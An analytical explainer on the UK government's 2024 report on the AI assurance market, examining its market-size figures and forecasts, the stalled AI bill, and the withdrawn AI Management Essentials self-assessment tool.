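# The UK report "Assuring a Responsible Future for AI" (November 2024)

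## What the report is and where it stands in UK AI policy

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* is a report on the UK market for AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems work as intended and deserve trust. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 6 November 2024. In the foreword, the secretary of state, Peter Kyle, called it the first survey of that market. Its main claim is economic. DSIT estimated that firms selling AI assurance in the UK generate £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the value of the goods and services they use up) and that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. It argued that government can help the market reach that size.

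DSIT wanted that growth partly because companies and the public may adopt AI more readily if someone credible has checked it. Assurance is also an industry in its own right, and Kyle cited the UK's cyber security assurance market, which he valued at nearly £4 billion. The press release announcing the report emphasised the economic benefit in its title, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*.

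### What AI assurance means

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an independent firm examines a company's accounts so that investors need not take the company's word for them. The UK government's guidance *Introduction to AI assurance* (February 2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves. Evaluating means judging those data against benchmarks, such as those in technical standards or regulators' guidance. Communicating means giving the result to the people who have to rely on it, in a report, a dashboard or perhaps, in future, a certificate.

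In one of the guidance's examples, a growing company has built and trained an AI system to sift job applicants, and it brings in an outside auditor to look for bias. The auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, asks for data and access to the system, and then measures which candidates the algorithm passes. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. Home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so a rule that looks neutral may discriminate. The auditor takes the findings to the developers, recommends changes and helps to make them, and so acts partly as a consultant.

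Besides data, an audit like this needs agreed criteria for what "bias" means for this tool, which metric to use, and how much bias is tolerable if the company is to use the tool. Technical standards should supply those criteria, and the UK government said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

It also matters who does the checking. Suppose the employer had bought the sifting tool from a software firm. Testing by the software firm would be first-party assurance, testing by the employer would be second-party assurance, and testing by an auditor independent of both would be third-party assurance. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on data and AI, argued in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) that checks by developers and buyers will often not be enough, because both have business interests in the result.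 The CDEI wanted people's trust in a system to match the evidence, since people can rely on a system that does not deserve it or turn down a good one because they have not seen convincing evidence.

### From the 2021 roadmap to the 2024 guidance

The policy behind DSIT's report began with that CDEI roadmap. The CDEI described the market as young and fragmented and named six areas that needed work: demand, the supply of assurance services, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research. It also warned of "ethics washing", in which companies commission the checks that help their reputation and skip those that might find problems. Much of this list reappears in the 2024 report, as might be expected, since the same unit was responsible for both. By then the CDEI had become DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), which commissioned the research.

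In March 2023, the Conservative government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Ministers chose these principles instead of a general AI law and left existing regulators to interpret them, each in its own field. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office would go on dealing with personal data, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices.

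These broad principles set out what a company should achieve, but not how it can show that it has done so. Officials intended companies to use assurance and technical standards for that. The February 2024 guidance was in effect a beginner's manual for assurance, and its examples included the recruitment audit and cases from waste sorting, online education and mortgage lending.

### The research behind the report

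DSIT drew on four studies. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, carried out the economic analysis behind the market figures. Its contract was worth £159,725 and ran from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024, under the Conservatives, according to the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2023). Labour won the general election in July 2024 and published the results four months later. The aim stayed the same under Labour. Officials under the Conservatives had already written in the award notice of developing a "globally leading" UK assurance market to encourage the use of safe AI.

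Another contractor, DG Cities, ran an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all of them knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%). Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), and only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The high figures should be read with some care, because risk assessment is routine in many businesses whether or not they use AI. DG Cities also interviewed 30 senior business leaders from connected and autonomous vehicles, financial services, and HR and recruitment, and found that people in these sectors talk about the same activity differently.

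Thinks Strategy and Consulting held focus groups with 35 people to explore the public's views. The sample was far too small to measure national opinion, but large enough to show how people reason. Participants mostly looked for shortcuts, such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark, rather than wanting to study an audit. They wanted more detail only where the stakes were high. They also said they would not trust assurance that came solely from a developer with a profit motive. DSIT used this last finding to argue for more independent providers.

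### Three diagnoses and four actions

DSIT says demand for assurance is weak because companies and consumers know too little about the risks of AI and how assurance can reduce them. Most buyers want to protect their reputation and may overlook other risks. Only 44% of the business leaders in the survey felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing UK regulations. Companies were also unsure how the rules would change. DSIT cited a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators that coordinate their work, which found that a growing number of UK buyers looked to foreign laws such as the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when buying assurance. This finding casts some doubt on DSIT's emphasis on awareness, because buyers who look abroad for legal requirements to meet may lack a reason to buy assurance more than they lack information.

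On the supply side, DSIT found that the UK had no system for establishing whether an assurance product can detect the harms it is supposed to detect, and that technical standards for such a system were still in development. It cited the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or included problematic metrics. Independent firms also struggle to get the access to models that they need to design good tests. Developers already have that access, so the firms best placed to find faults in an AI system often have a financial stake in the results. DSIT suggested that this access might explain why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK.

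The last problem is that sectors and countries use different terms. People in the vehicle sector tended to say "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI and recruiters "ethical" AI, while financial firms preferred "AI risk management" to "AI assurance". The US standards institute, NIST, also uses "risk management". DSIT feared that a check from one sector or country would mean little in another, hampering trade in both AI and assurance. In the survey, 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's regulatory approach and other countries'.

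DSIT promised four actions in response:

- An AI Assurance Platform would bring guidance and tools together in one place, including AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool on which a public consultation opened the same day.
- A "Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance", due by the end of 2024, would set out how to build a market of trustworthy independent providers.
- The RTA would work with the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's research and testing body for advanced AI, to develop and spread new assurance techniques, with additional funding for AISI's grants.
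- A Terminology Tool for Responsible AI would define the key terms in use in the UK and other countries and explain how they relate to each other.

These measures offer information, coordination and research money. They do not require developers to open their models to auditors, or employers to hire auditors. Any such requirement would have to come from legislation.

### The promised AI bill

When DSIT published the report, it cited the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's plans for legislation, and wrote that the government intended to introduce binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems. Existing regulators would continue to deal with AI in their own sectors. The speech was more tentative than DSIT's account. In the UK government's text of *The King's Speech 2024*, ministers undertook only to "seek to establish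 the appropriate legislation". Reuters noted in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that their programme of more than 35 bills included no specific law on AI. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the legislation would also put AISI on a statutory footing.

DSIT argued that, whatever the law became, companies would need some way to show that they complied with it, and that assurance could reduce risks in the meantime. This is a reasonable argument that assurance is useful, since a bias audit can help an employer meet its duties under equality law with or without an AI act. But it is a weaker argument that companies will pay for assurance. The bill would not have changed that for most companies, because it was to cover only a few frontier developers and not, for example, an employer using software to sift job applications.

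The promised bill did not appear. Computer Weekly's 2026 opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* mentioned talk of a draft being ready at the end of 2024, and criticised the lack of either a bill or a consultation some 20 months after the original promise.

The next major policy step was the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which aimed to speed up the use of AI across the country. It included AI Growth Zones for new infrastructure, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity and a National Data Library. In *Part 1* of its guide to AI regulation, the law firm RPC says the plan shifts regulators' focus from enforcement to promoting AI in their sectors. This could help or hurt the assurance market. More AI in use means more systems to check, which is how DSIT expected the market to grow, but a regulator whose task is to promote AI may ask fewer companies for proof that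 their systems are safe or fair. RPC also notes that a private member's bill to create a national AI Authority, introduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, got no further than its first reading.

In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, declined to give a timetable for a bill in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later, in another answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan restated the approach of the 2023 white paper, saying that the government believed the law should regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use.

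The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin called the absence conspicuous in its briefing *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made the same point in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, and recalled that Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged "binding regulation". The government instead offered a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes" where businesses can try out new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions.

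In July 2026, the government broke up DSIT and moved its functions to several other departments. The Cabinet Office, which announced this in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), took over responsibility for AI strategy and for AISI (by then the AI Security Institute).

Pressure for a law came from Parliament that autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), called for comprehensive legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of the existing specialist regulators. Two days earlier the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs pointed out that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and that AISI depended on developers'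 voluntary cooperation. They listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical gaps. They also thought the UK could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance, which had been the commercial hope in 2024.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the government's position in evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026. According to the transcript Labour MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham proposed four principles for the G20 countries to discuss: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He used "independent verification" to mean that outside experts, possibly working within the AI labs, would check whether developers are managing risks effectively. This is third-party assurance for the most powerful models, which the promised bill was to cover.

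*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Burnham hopes to reach agreement on a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, though some safeguards may have to start sooner. The government has set no timetable for a domestic bill. For now, the employer with the sifting tool must comply with data protection and equality law, but can decide for itself whether to pay for an audit.

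## How the report measured the market, and how far the figures hold

DSIT attributed its £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA) to 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK and employ an estimated 12,572 people. Most of these firms do not specialise in assurance:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also supply assurance | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things | 182 |
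| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which use AI and carry out assurance themselves | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

Some of these firms sell advice, training and help setting up procedures, and others sell technical tools for testing AI systems. Many of the specialised companies' customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where buyers are used to having their work checked. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services. The 33 in-house adopters are an odd inclusion by that standard, because a bank that checks its own lending model is not providing a commercial service, even though the work may be valuable.

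### What the main report leaves unexplained

There is no official statistic for the size of this market. The UK classifies businesses by industry codes, and AI does not have one, as DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023) points out. Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* reports a similar difficulty in a neighbouring field. A distinct data assurance market was hard to identify because firms in several traditional sectors may have included data assurance in their existing services.

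Frontier's full assessment of AI assurance is in an annex to DSIT's report. The main report gives the results but very little of the working. It leaves out how Frontier found the firms, what a firm had to do to count as a supplier, and how Frontier separated assurance from the rest of a company's business. The last omission matters a great deal because 440 of the 524 firms are not specialists. Developers test their models as a normal part of building them, so the more of that testing Frontier counted as assurance, the larger the market would look.

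According to DSIT, specialised companies and developers account for 96% of the assurance workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or between two and three each, so Frontier seems to have counted only the staff who work on assurance. This is sensible, but with so few assurance staff, two in five of the 524 firms add very little to the market, and the total makes the market look broader than it is.

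The £1.01 billion of GVA averages about £1.9 million for each of the 524 firms, or about £80,000 per employee. The 84 specialised companies contribute £0.36 billion of the total, about £4.3 million each, while the other 440 average about £1.5 million.

DSIT describes the specialised companies as mostly microbusinesses (fewer than ten employees) and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). At £80,000 per employee, a company would need more than 50 people to produce £4.3 million. Small businesses have fewer than 50 employees, so the average specialist would be a medium-sized company, and most microbusinesses would fall far below the average.

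A few large companies could explain this. In the 2023 sector study, the average large AI company contributed about £34 million of GVA, and the average medium-sized one only about £1 million. Ten specialists of the larger size would account for nearly all of the £0.36 billion. Small and micro AI companies had negative GVA as a group. This is possible because GVA is roughly pay plus profits, and many young companies make losses larger than their wage bill. Assurance firms may do better, since advice costs less to develop than software. But DSIT does not break the £0.36 billion down by company size, so it is unclear whether it comes from many small specialists or a few large ones.

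### From 17 specialists to 84

DSIT's main evidence of recent growth is that the 2023 sector study found 17 specialised AI assurance companies. A rise to 84 "in the space of 2 years" would be almost fivefold, but the two studies looked for different things.

The earlier study aimed to map the whole AI industry. DSIT's contractors, led by the consultancy Perspective Economics, used software from the company glass.ai to read websites, news and other sources. They used 217 keywords and categories to cut a list of 3,421 companies to 3,170, according to the study's methodological appendix. A company counted as "dedicated" if its main source of revenue was its own AI product or service. The 17 assurance companies came from this group, so the contractors might have missed an auditor that tests other people's AI but builds none itself.

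The 2024 report counted a company as specialised if assurance was part of its core offering. This is a looser test than requiring assurance to be the company's main source of revenue, and Frontier was searching specifically for assurance suppliers. Such a search should find more of them even if the market has not grown.

The financial figures also suggest that the two groups are not comparable. The 17 companies had a combined revenue of a little over £34 million, or about £2 million each on average. The 84 companies had £360 million in gross value added (GVA), which is normally smaller than revenue. If the two groups were comparable, the specialists' output would have grown more than tenfold in about two years.

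The increase from 17 to 84 assurance companies probably reflects both new companies and a wider search, but DSIT's figures do not show how much each contributed. The number of AI companies of all kinds rose by 85% between 2022 and 2024, to more than 5,800, according to the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. At that pace, 17 assurance companies would have become about 31. DSIT also says that 80% of the UK-based specialists show "growth signals", although it does not define these in the main report.

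DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gave a third count in September 2025. Its foreword refers to "over 524 companies operating in the market", but in the introduction DSIT says that its November 2024 analysis identified an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms. The figure of 161 is not in the main 2024 report, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it.

The wording suggests that the count of 524 suppliers includes foreign companies operating in the UK and the count of 161 does not. That would make nearly 70% of the suppliers foreign, but the 2023 sector study found that only 10% of AI companies in the UK had their headquarters abroad. Frontier may instead have identified 161 firms individually and estimated the rest. If most of the suppliers were UK branches of foreign firms, the market would be a weaker base for the export industry that the policy aims to build.

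### Comparing the UK with other countries

DSIT says the UK also has a larger assurance market relative to the size of its economy than the US, Germany or France. A footnote in the PDF version explains that DSIT measured the size of each economy by its total GDP in 2023. The US market could therefore be several times larger than the UK's and still be smaller relative to GDP.

The ratio is a fair way to compare countries of different sizes, but it is a weak guide to which country's firms are likely to win business abroad, because an American supplier with a large home market may have more money to spend on research and sales. The main report does not give the ratios or the sizes of the other three markets, or state whether Frontier searched for firms the same way in each country. If Frontier knew the UK market best and searched it most thoroughly, the UK market would look larger for that reason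 alone.

### Why demand might be too low

DSIT argues that the market could already be much bigger. It estimates a gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion between current turnover and "possible market demand expenditure". Turnover is what customers pay a firm, before subtracting what the firm pays its suppliers, so these figures cannot simply be added to the £1.01 billion of GVA. Large AI companies in the 2023 sector study produced 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue. At that ratio, the gap would be worth about £0.65 billion to £3 billion of GVA.

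The estimate is very uncertain, since the top of the range is almost five times the bottom. It also measures what customers might spend, not what they have tried to buy. The consultancy Frontier Economics says in its summary of the research, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, that the people it interviewed suggested supply was lagging behind possible demand. Some of the people who know this market best also sell assurance, so they have reason to be optimistic about demand.

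Frontier names four barriers that keep the market below its potential: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. All four are standard ideas in economics, and the example of the employer with software for sifting job applicants can illustrate them.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. An employer cannot easily tell a thorough bias audit from a superficial one, so it may choose the cheaper one. Good auditors then struggle to charge for better work. The auditor, in turn, knows much less about how the system works than the developer of the software being audited.

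A positive externality is a benefit that goes to someone who did not pay for it. If the audit leads the developer to fix the software, job applicants and other employers who use the same product benefit too. The employer who paid for the audit has no reason to count those benefits when deciding how much to spend, so companies will tend to buy less assurance than would be worthwhile for society.

The employer may put off an audit if it is uncertain which rules will apply next year, or whether it will still be using the same software. Coordination failure occurs when everyone would gain from acting together but nobody has enough reason to go first. For example, auditors want an agreed standard before they invest in a service, but standards bodies need experience from real audits to write a good standard.

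These barriers need different remedies. Better information can help a buyer recognise a good audit, but it does not make the buyer pay for benefits to other people. Economists usually look to subsidies or legal requirements for that. Frontier's five suggested policy areas therefore include incentives for companies to take up assurance, along with awareness campaigns, accreditation schemes, support for research and new consortiums. DSIT's four actions in 2024 covered awareness, research and coordination much more fully than incentives. The closest to an incentive was DSIT's plan to build its self-assessment tool into government procurement in the medium term.

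### The £6.53 billion forecast

In his foreword to the 2024 report, Peter Kyle wrote that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 "if action is taken". The UK government was more definite in its press release, announcing that the market was "set to grow six-fold by 2035", unlocking more than £6.5 billion.

The body of the report gives a different basis for the forecast. DSIT says the market could reach £6.53 billion if it keeps growing at a similar rate to the last five years, "even if many current market barriers continue to exist", and Frontier Economics says the same in its summary. Government action would therefore account only for growth above that, for which the 2024 report gives no figure. Kyle's word "beyond" makes his sentence just about consistent with this, but most readers would take it to mean that the £6.53 billion depends on the government's programme.

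The phrase "£6.5 billion over next decade" in the press release's title could also mislead. The forecast is for GVA in 2035 alone, not a total for the decade, and about £1 billion of it already existed in 2024.

Growing from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035 means multiplying by almost 6.5 in 11 years:

(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18.5% a year

At this rate the market would double about every four years. The starting date is a little uncertain, because *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024, before full-year accounts for 2024 could exist. Counting from 2023 would lower the rate to just under 17%.

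Young industries can grow this fast for a few years, usually from a small base, but sustaining that pace for more than a decade is harder. The forecast assumes the market will do so, and the main report gives neither the yearly figures behind the past growth rate nor a range of outcomes for 2035.

The 18.5% annual growth rate is also hard to reconcile with the rise from 17 specialised companies to 84. At that rate, the whole market would have added about £0.3 billion of GVA in the two years before 2024. If the specialists went from £34 million of revenue to £360 million of GVA in that time, they alone would have added more than that, and the rest of the market would have had to shrink. This is another reason to doubt that the two counts of specialists are comparable.

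DSIT also argued that the assurance market will grow because assurance is a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it rises as more people use AI. This is plausible, although companies can use more AI without paying anyone to check it. DSIT supported the argument with a US trade body's prediction that the UK AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035. That is roughly 30 times the revenue that the government's own sector study gives for UK AI companies in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of the AI market, but the prediction is weak support for a forecast about assurance.

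### The £18.8 billion forecast

Ten months later DSIT published a figure almost three times as high. In the foreword to the 2025 roadmap, the junior minister Feryal Clark wrote that removing the barriers to widespread use of AI could take the market to "over £18.8 billion" of GVA by 2035. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Clark (2025) instead gave that figure as a maximum, saying the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion.

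The market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years to rise from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion. DSIT does not give a source for the £18.8 billion. It lists the economic analysis of the assurance market among the research behind the roadmap, so the figure may be a more optimistic scenario from Frontier's work. But Frontier's summary mentions only £6.53 billion, and Karner and colleagues cite Frontier for the £1.01 billion but the roadmap for the £18.8 billion.

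The £18.8 billion also depends on a different condition, the removal of barriers to using AI across the whole economy. These could include anything from a shortage of skilled staff to the cost of computing. The 2024 report was about barriers within the assurance market, such as poor access to models and a lack of standards. DSIT could carry out its whole roadmap and still have little influence over most of the wider barriers.

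The condition attached to the forecast has since become vaguer. In June 2026 the technology trade association techUK repeated the forecast in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, saying the market could reach nearly £19 billion "if the right conditions are created".

### Assurance and the wider AI sector

The government's annual studies of the AI sector offer a rough check on these numbers. They put the GVA of UK AI companies at £3.7 billion in the first study, £5.8 billion for 2023 in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, and £11.8 billion for 2024. The assurance estimate of £1.01 billion would be about 17% of the 2023 figure or 9% of the 2024 figure.

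Neither percentage is a true share, because the studies cover different firms. The sector studies count companies that make AI products, infrastructure or services. The first left out companies that only adopt AI made by others, partly to avoid double counting. The assurance estimate includes 33 adopters, and may also include diversified firms that advise on AI without qualifying as AI companies. But many of the 225 developers are probably in both sets of figures.

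The assurance estimate looks high compared with employment in the AI sector. DSIT counted 86,139 AI-related jobs in the sector in 2024, about seven for every person in assurance. In the first sector study, only a relatively small proportion of the dedicated companies selling AI services were specifically concerned with ethics, trust and fairness. One assurance worker for every seven people in AI is believable if much of developers' testing of their own models counts as assurance, but much less so if the figure describes only independent auditors, the firms DSIT most wanted to encourage.

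The AI sector, on the other hand, has grown much faster than 18.5% a year. Its GVA doubled between 2023 and 2024, and its revenue rose by about 68% to £23.9 billion. Diversified companies, which include large technology companies such as Amazon and IBM, accounted for 96% of the extra revenue, while revenue at dedicated AI companies rose by only 9%. If demand for assurance also comes mainly from large technology companies, their own testing teams may do much of the work, and specialist assurance firms may grow more slowly than the headline figures for AI suggest.

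The government measured the AI sector every year from 2022 to 2025 in its *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, now a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) series, but there appears to be no comparable update for assurance. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) doesn't replace the 2024 estimate because it covers a neighbouring market, firms that sell security for software and AI. The roadmap in 2025, and Karner and colleagues and techUK in 2026, used the original figure of about £1 billion. The 2024 forecast implies a market of about £1.4 billion by 2026, and the roadmap's forecast implies about £1.7 billion, but there is no new measurement to compare with either.

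## The platform, the self-assessment tool and the terminology tool

DSIT planned to help companies understand and buy assurance by creating a website, a self-assessment questionnaire and a guide to terminology. It withdrew the questionnaire in February 2026. There appears to be no public record that it launched the website or the guide under the names it had announced.

### What business leaders knew

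The case for these measures rested mainly on DG Cities' survey, in which only 44% of business leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI complies with UK regulations. DSIT reported that the leaders cited limited understanding of assurance as one of the biggest barriers. The question measured confidence rather than compliance, so some of the others may comply without knowing how to prove it, and assurance could help them.

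Familiarity with assurance techniques ranged from 98% for risk assessments to 35% for red teaming. In between, 61% knew of conformity assessments, which check a product against a set of requirements. Only 37% knew of model cards, short documents in which a developer describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

DSIT also pointed to the 43% of firms that felt unsure of both UK and foreign rules, and to differences in vocabulary between sectors. Little evidence existed of how UK managers understood the language of assurance before this research, published as DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*.

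The survey provides weaker evidence that vocabulary is a major obstacle. When DG Cities asked what made the terminology hard to understand and use, 31% of respondents cited a lack of international standardisation. About a quarter chose each of the other problems DSIT lists, such as unclear definitions or limited understanding within their own organisation.

One interviewee from the vehicle industry doubted that language was the problem. In a fuller version of the interview, which DG Cities' research director quotes in *Lost in translation* (Houghton), the interviewee wanted to know what regulators expect to see and "how much evidence is enough evidence". A regulator or a standards body has to decide that, so a glossary cannot provide the answer.

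### The AI Assurance Platform

DSIT described the platform as a "one-stop-shop" for companies that develop or use AI. It would hold DSIT's introductory guidance and its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of real examples. DSIT also promised new material, starting with an "AI Essentials" toolkit modelled on Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic cyber security. According to Computer Weekly, the platform would set out "clear steps" for carrying out impact assessments and evaluations, and for reviewing data used in AI systems.

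Computer Weekly reported that the platform launched on 6 November 2024. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because DSIT wrote in its report, published the same day, that it was still "seeking to develop" the platform.

The nearest thing to the promised platform is DSIT's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a collection of GOV.UK pages. One group, the "AI Assurance Toolkit", explains how assurance techniques can support responsible AI. The others cover data-driven tools, public attitudes to AI, and a standard that public bodies use to publish details of their algorithms. But this toolkit is older than the promise. DSIT first published it in March 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *This is not a drill*, and updated it around the time of the report, according to TransportXtra's *Responsible AI toolkit updated* (2024).

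DSIT may have decided that the existing collection could serve the same purpose as the platform, but it does not appear to have said so. Neither its 2025 roadmap nor its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), which lists the support available to firms, mentions the platform. These omissions do not show that officials abandoned it. The roadmap was mainly about independent providers, while the platform was for their customers. The government broke up DSIT in July 2026, which made it harder to tell who would be responsible for finishing the work.

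Much of the planned content already exists. The portfolio has 75 entries, according to *Document type*, a technical page about GOV.UK's search index. They include a method for assessing how algorithms affect the quality of work and a bias audit for New York's law, done with synthetic data. An employer could learn what an audit involves from these entries. It could also use DSIT's March 2024 guidance for companies buying AI for recruitment.

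A single site would make this material easier to find, which matters most to small firms with nobody to search for it. It would do less to help the employer tell a thorough auditor from a superficial one, because that requires independent judgement of the services on offer, and DSIT planned only to gather them in one place.

### AI Management Essentials

DSIT made more progress with AI Management Essentials (AIME), the first planned part of the AI Essentials toolkit. The consultation document, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), contains a full draft of the questionnaire. AIME was mainly for start-ups and SMEs, but organisations of any size that develop or use AI could use it. It assessed how an organisation manages AI and did not test the AI itself. An employer could therefore score well while using a biased tool to sift job applications, at least until its procedures caught the problem.

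DSIT based AIME's questions on themes common to three documents: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation; NIST's risk management framework, which is voluntary US guidance; and the EU AI Act, which is law. It then tested a prototype in three pilots with industry and three workshops, one of which was for SMEs. DSIT chose international sources partly so that AIME would fit with other countries' approaches, but completing the questionnaire would not have shown that a company complied with any of the three documents.

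The draft has 54 multiple-choice questions, counting sub-questions, in ten sections:

| Area | Sections | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record; AI policy; fairness | Do you keep a record of the AI systems you develop and use? |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment; risk assessment; data management; bias mitigation; data protection | Have you defined the point at which you would have to stop using a system? |
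| Communication | Issue reporting; third-party communication | Can employees, users and outsiders report concerns or failures? |

Most answers are yes or no, or a choice between all, some and none of the organisation's AI systems. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but it left both out of the consultation.

Suppose the employer with the sifting software filled in the draft. The fairness section asks whether the employer uses AI that directly affects individuals, which it does, and then whether it has a clear definition of fairness for that system. If so, further questions ask how it detects unfair outcomes, whether it monitors them over time and how often it reviews the process. If it has no definition, it skips these questions.

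The section on bias has a more serious flaw. A company that buys ready-made AI must say whether it has records of the full extent of the data used to train it. The employer probably has none, because the software firm is unlikely to have shared them. If it says no, it skips the next question, about whether it has carried out due diligence on the training data. DSIT explains there that due diligence could include asking the developer for the results of a bias audit. The employer would miss this advice, even though being unable to see the training data is a good reason to ask for an audit.

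DSIT could have fixed this easily, and its planned recommendations might have filled the gap. Other criticisms concerned the whole format. RAI UK, a research programme on responsible AI, found the tool well structured but pointed out that most questions in the impact section are about whether a company has carried out an assessment, not what the impacts are. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, criticised the yes/no format in its *DSIT Consultation* and asked for supplementary evidence. It also suggested a certificate for suppliers that complete AIME and a central list of these suppliers. DSIT had not planned to offer formal certification.

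### The plan for government contracts

AIME was to be voluntary for most companies, but DSIT was considering a requirement that companies selling AI products and services to the government complete the questionnaire and demonstrate a baseline of responsible management. This would have given those suppliers a commercial reason to improve their procedures even if they saw little benefit in assurance itself.

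It would also have changed the purpose of the answers. A company that completes a questionnaire for its own use has good reason to be honest, since it wants to find its weaknesses, but one bidding for a contract has a reason to tick the most favourable box. Respondents to the consultation saw this problem and said someone would need to audit the answers.

### The consultation and the withdrawal

The consultation closed on 29 January 2025, and the government published its response on 6 February 2026. DSIT analysed 65 responses, 61 from an online survey and four by email. They came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services, according to the consultation page, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*. DSIT does not say how many small firms replied. It also describes the results in phrases such as "the vast majority" without giving numbers,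 so it is hard to know how many respondents held any particular view.

DSIT's response to the consultation, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), reports that the vast majority of respondents considered the tool valuable and its structure sensible. Professional bodies for accountants and HR staff also saw the need for it. ICAEW's *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) agrees that SMEs struggle to find their way through the growing mass of rules and guidance. CIPD's *Response to AI Management Essentials tool* calls the questionnaire clear and easy to understand, but asks for more support for SMEs if the government builds the tool into procurement.

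Respondents mainly complained that one questionnaire could not suit every organisation. Some questions applied only to developers, and companies that buy AI often cannot see how the supplier built it. Small firms might not understand the technical terms or have the staff to introduce the procedures needed for a high score. Respondents suggested separate routes through the questionnaire for organisations of different sizes and roles. They also wanted templates, case studies and concrete recommendations. Some asked for clearer links to the law, and others for more on monitoring AI after its introduction and on training employees.

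An overwhelming majority agreed that a procurement requirement would encourage companies to manage AI responsibly. Most also accepted that it could harm competition by putting small suppliers at a disadvantage. Many thought the government could limit this harm, for example by phasing in the requirement and making it less demanding for small firms or low-value contracts.

DSIT decided not to publish AIME, and so not to require it in procurement. It accepted that the scope had been too broad and said it would focus future guidance on SMEs that use AI. It also referred to existing support, such as the adoption framework from BridgeAI, a government-funded programme that helps businesses adopt AI.

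The feedback seems a better reason for redesigning AIME than for withdrawing it. DSIT had already proposed turning the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree, and almost everyone supported the idea. The tree could have given developers and buyers different questions. The need for audits was harder to address, because auditing suppliers' answers would have taken time and money. DSIT reports this concern but does not say whether it influenced the decision to withdraw AIME.

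DSIT also declined to link the tool to specific laws or standards because there are many and they change often. Such links would need constant updating, but many of the companies in DG Cities' survey were unsure how to show that they complied with UK rules, and a tool that does not identify which rules apply to them would only partly help.

### What companies can use instead

There seems to be no direct replacement. DSIT's promise of guidance for SMEs was tentative, referring to "any work we undertake", and the government does not appear to have published any such guidance by December 2026.

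Other guidance covers some of the same topics. *AI Governance for Business* (March 2026) helps organisations describe and catalogue how they use AI, and identify and reduce the risks. It grew out of BridgeAI work on agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries. A company could use it to build the kind of record that AIME's first section covers. DSIT's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for people who design, buy or deliver AI products.

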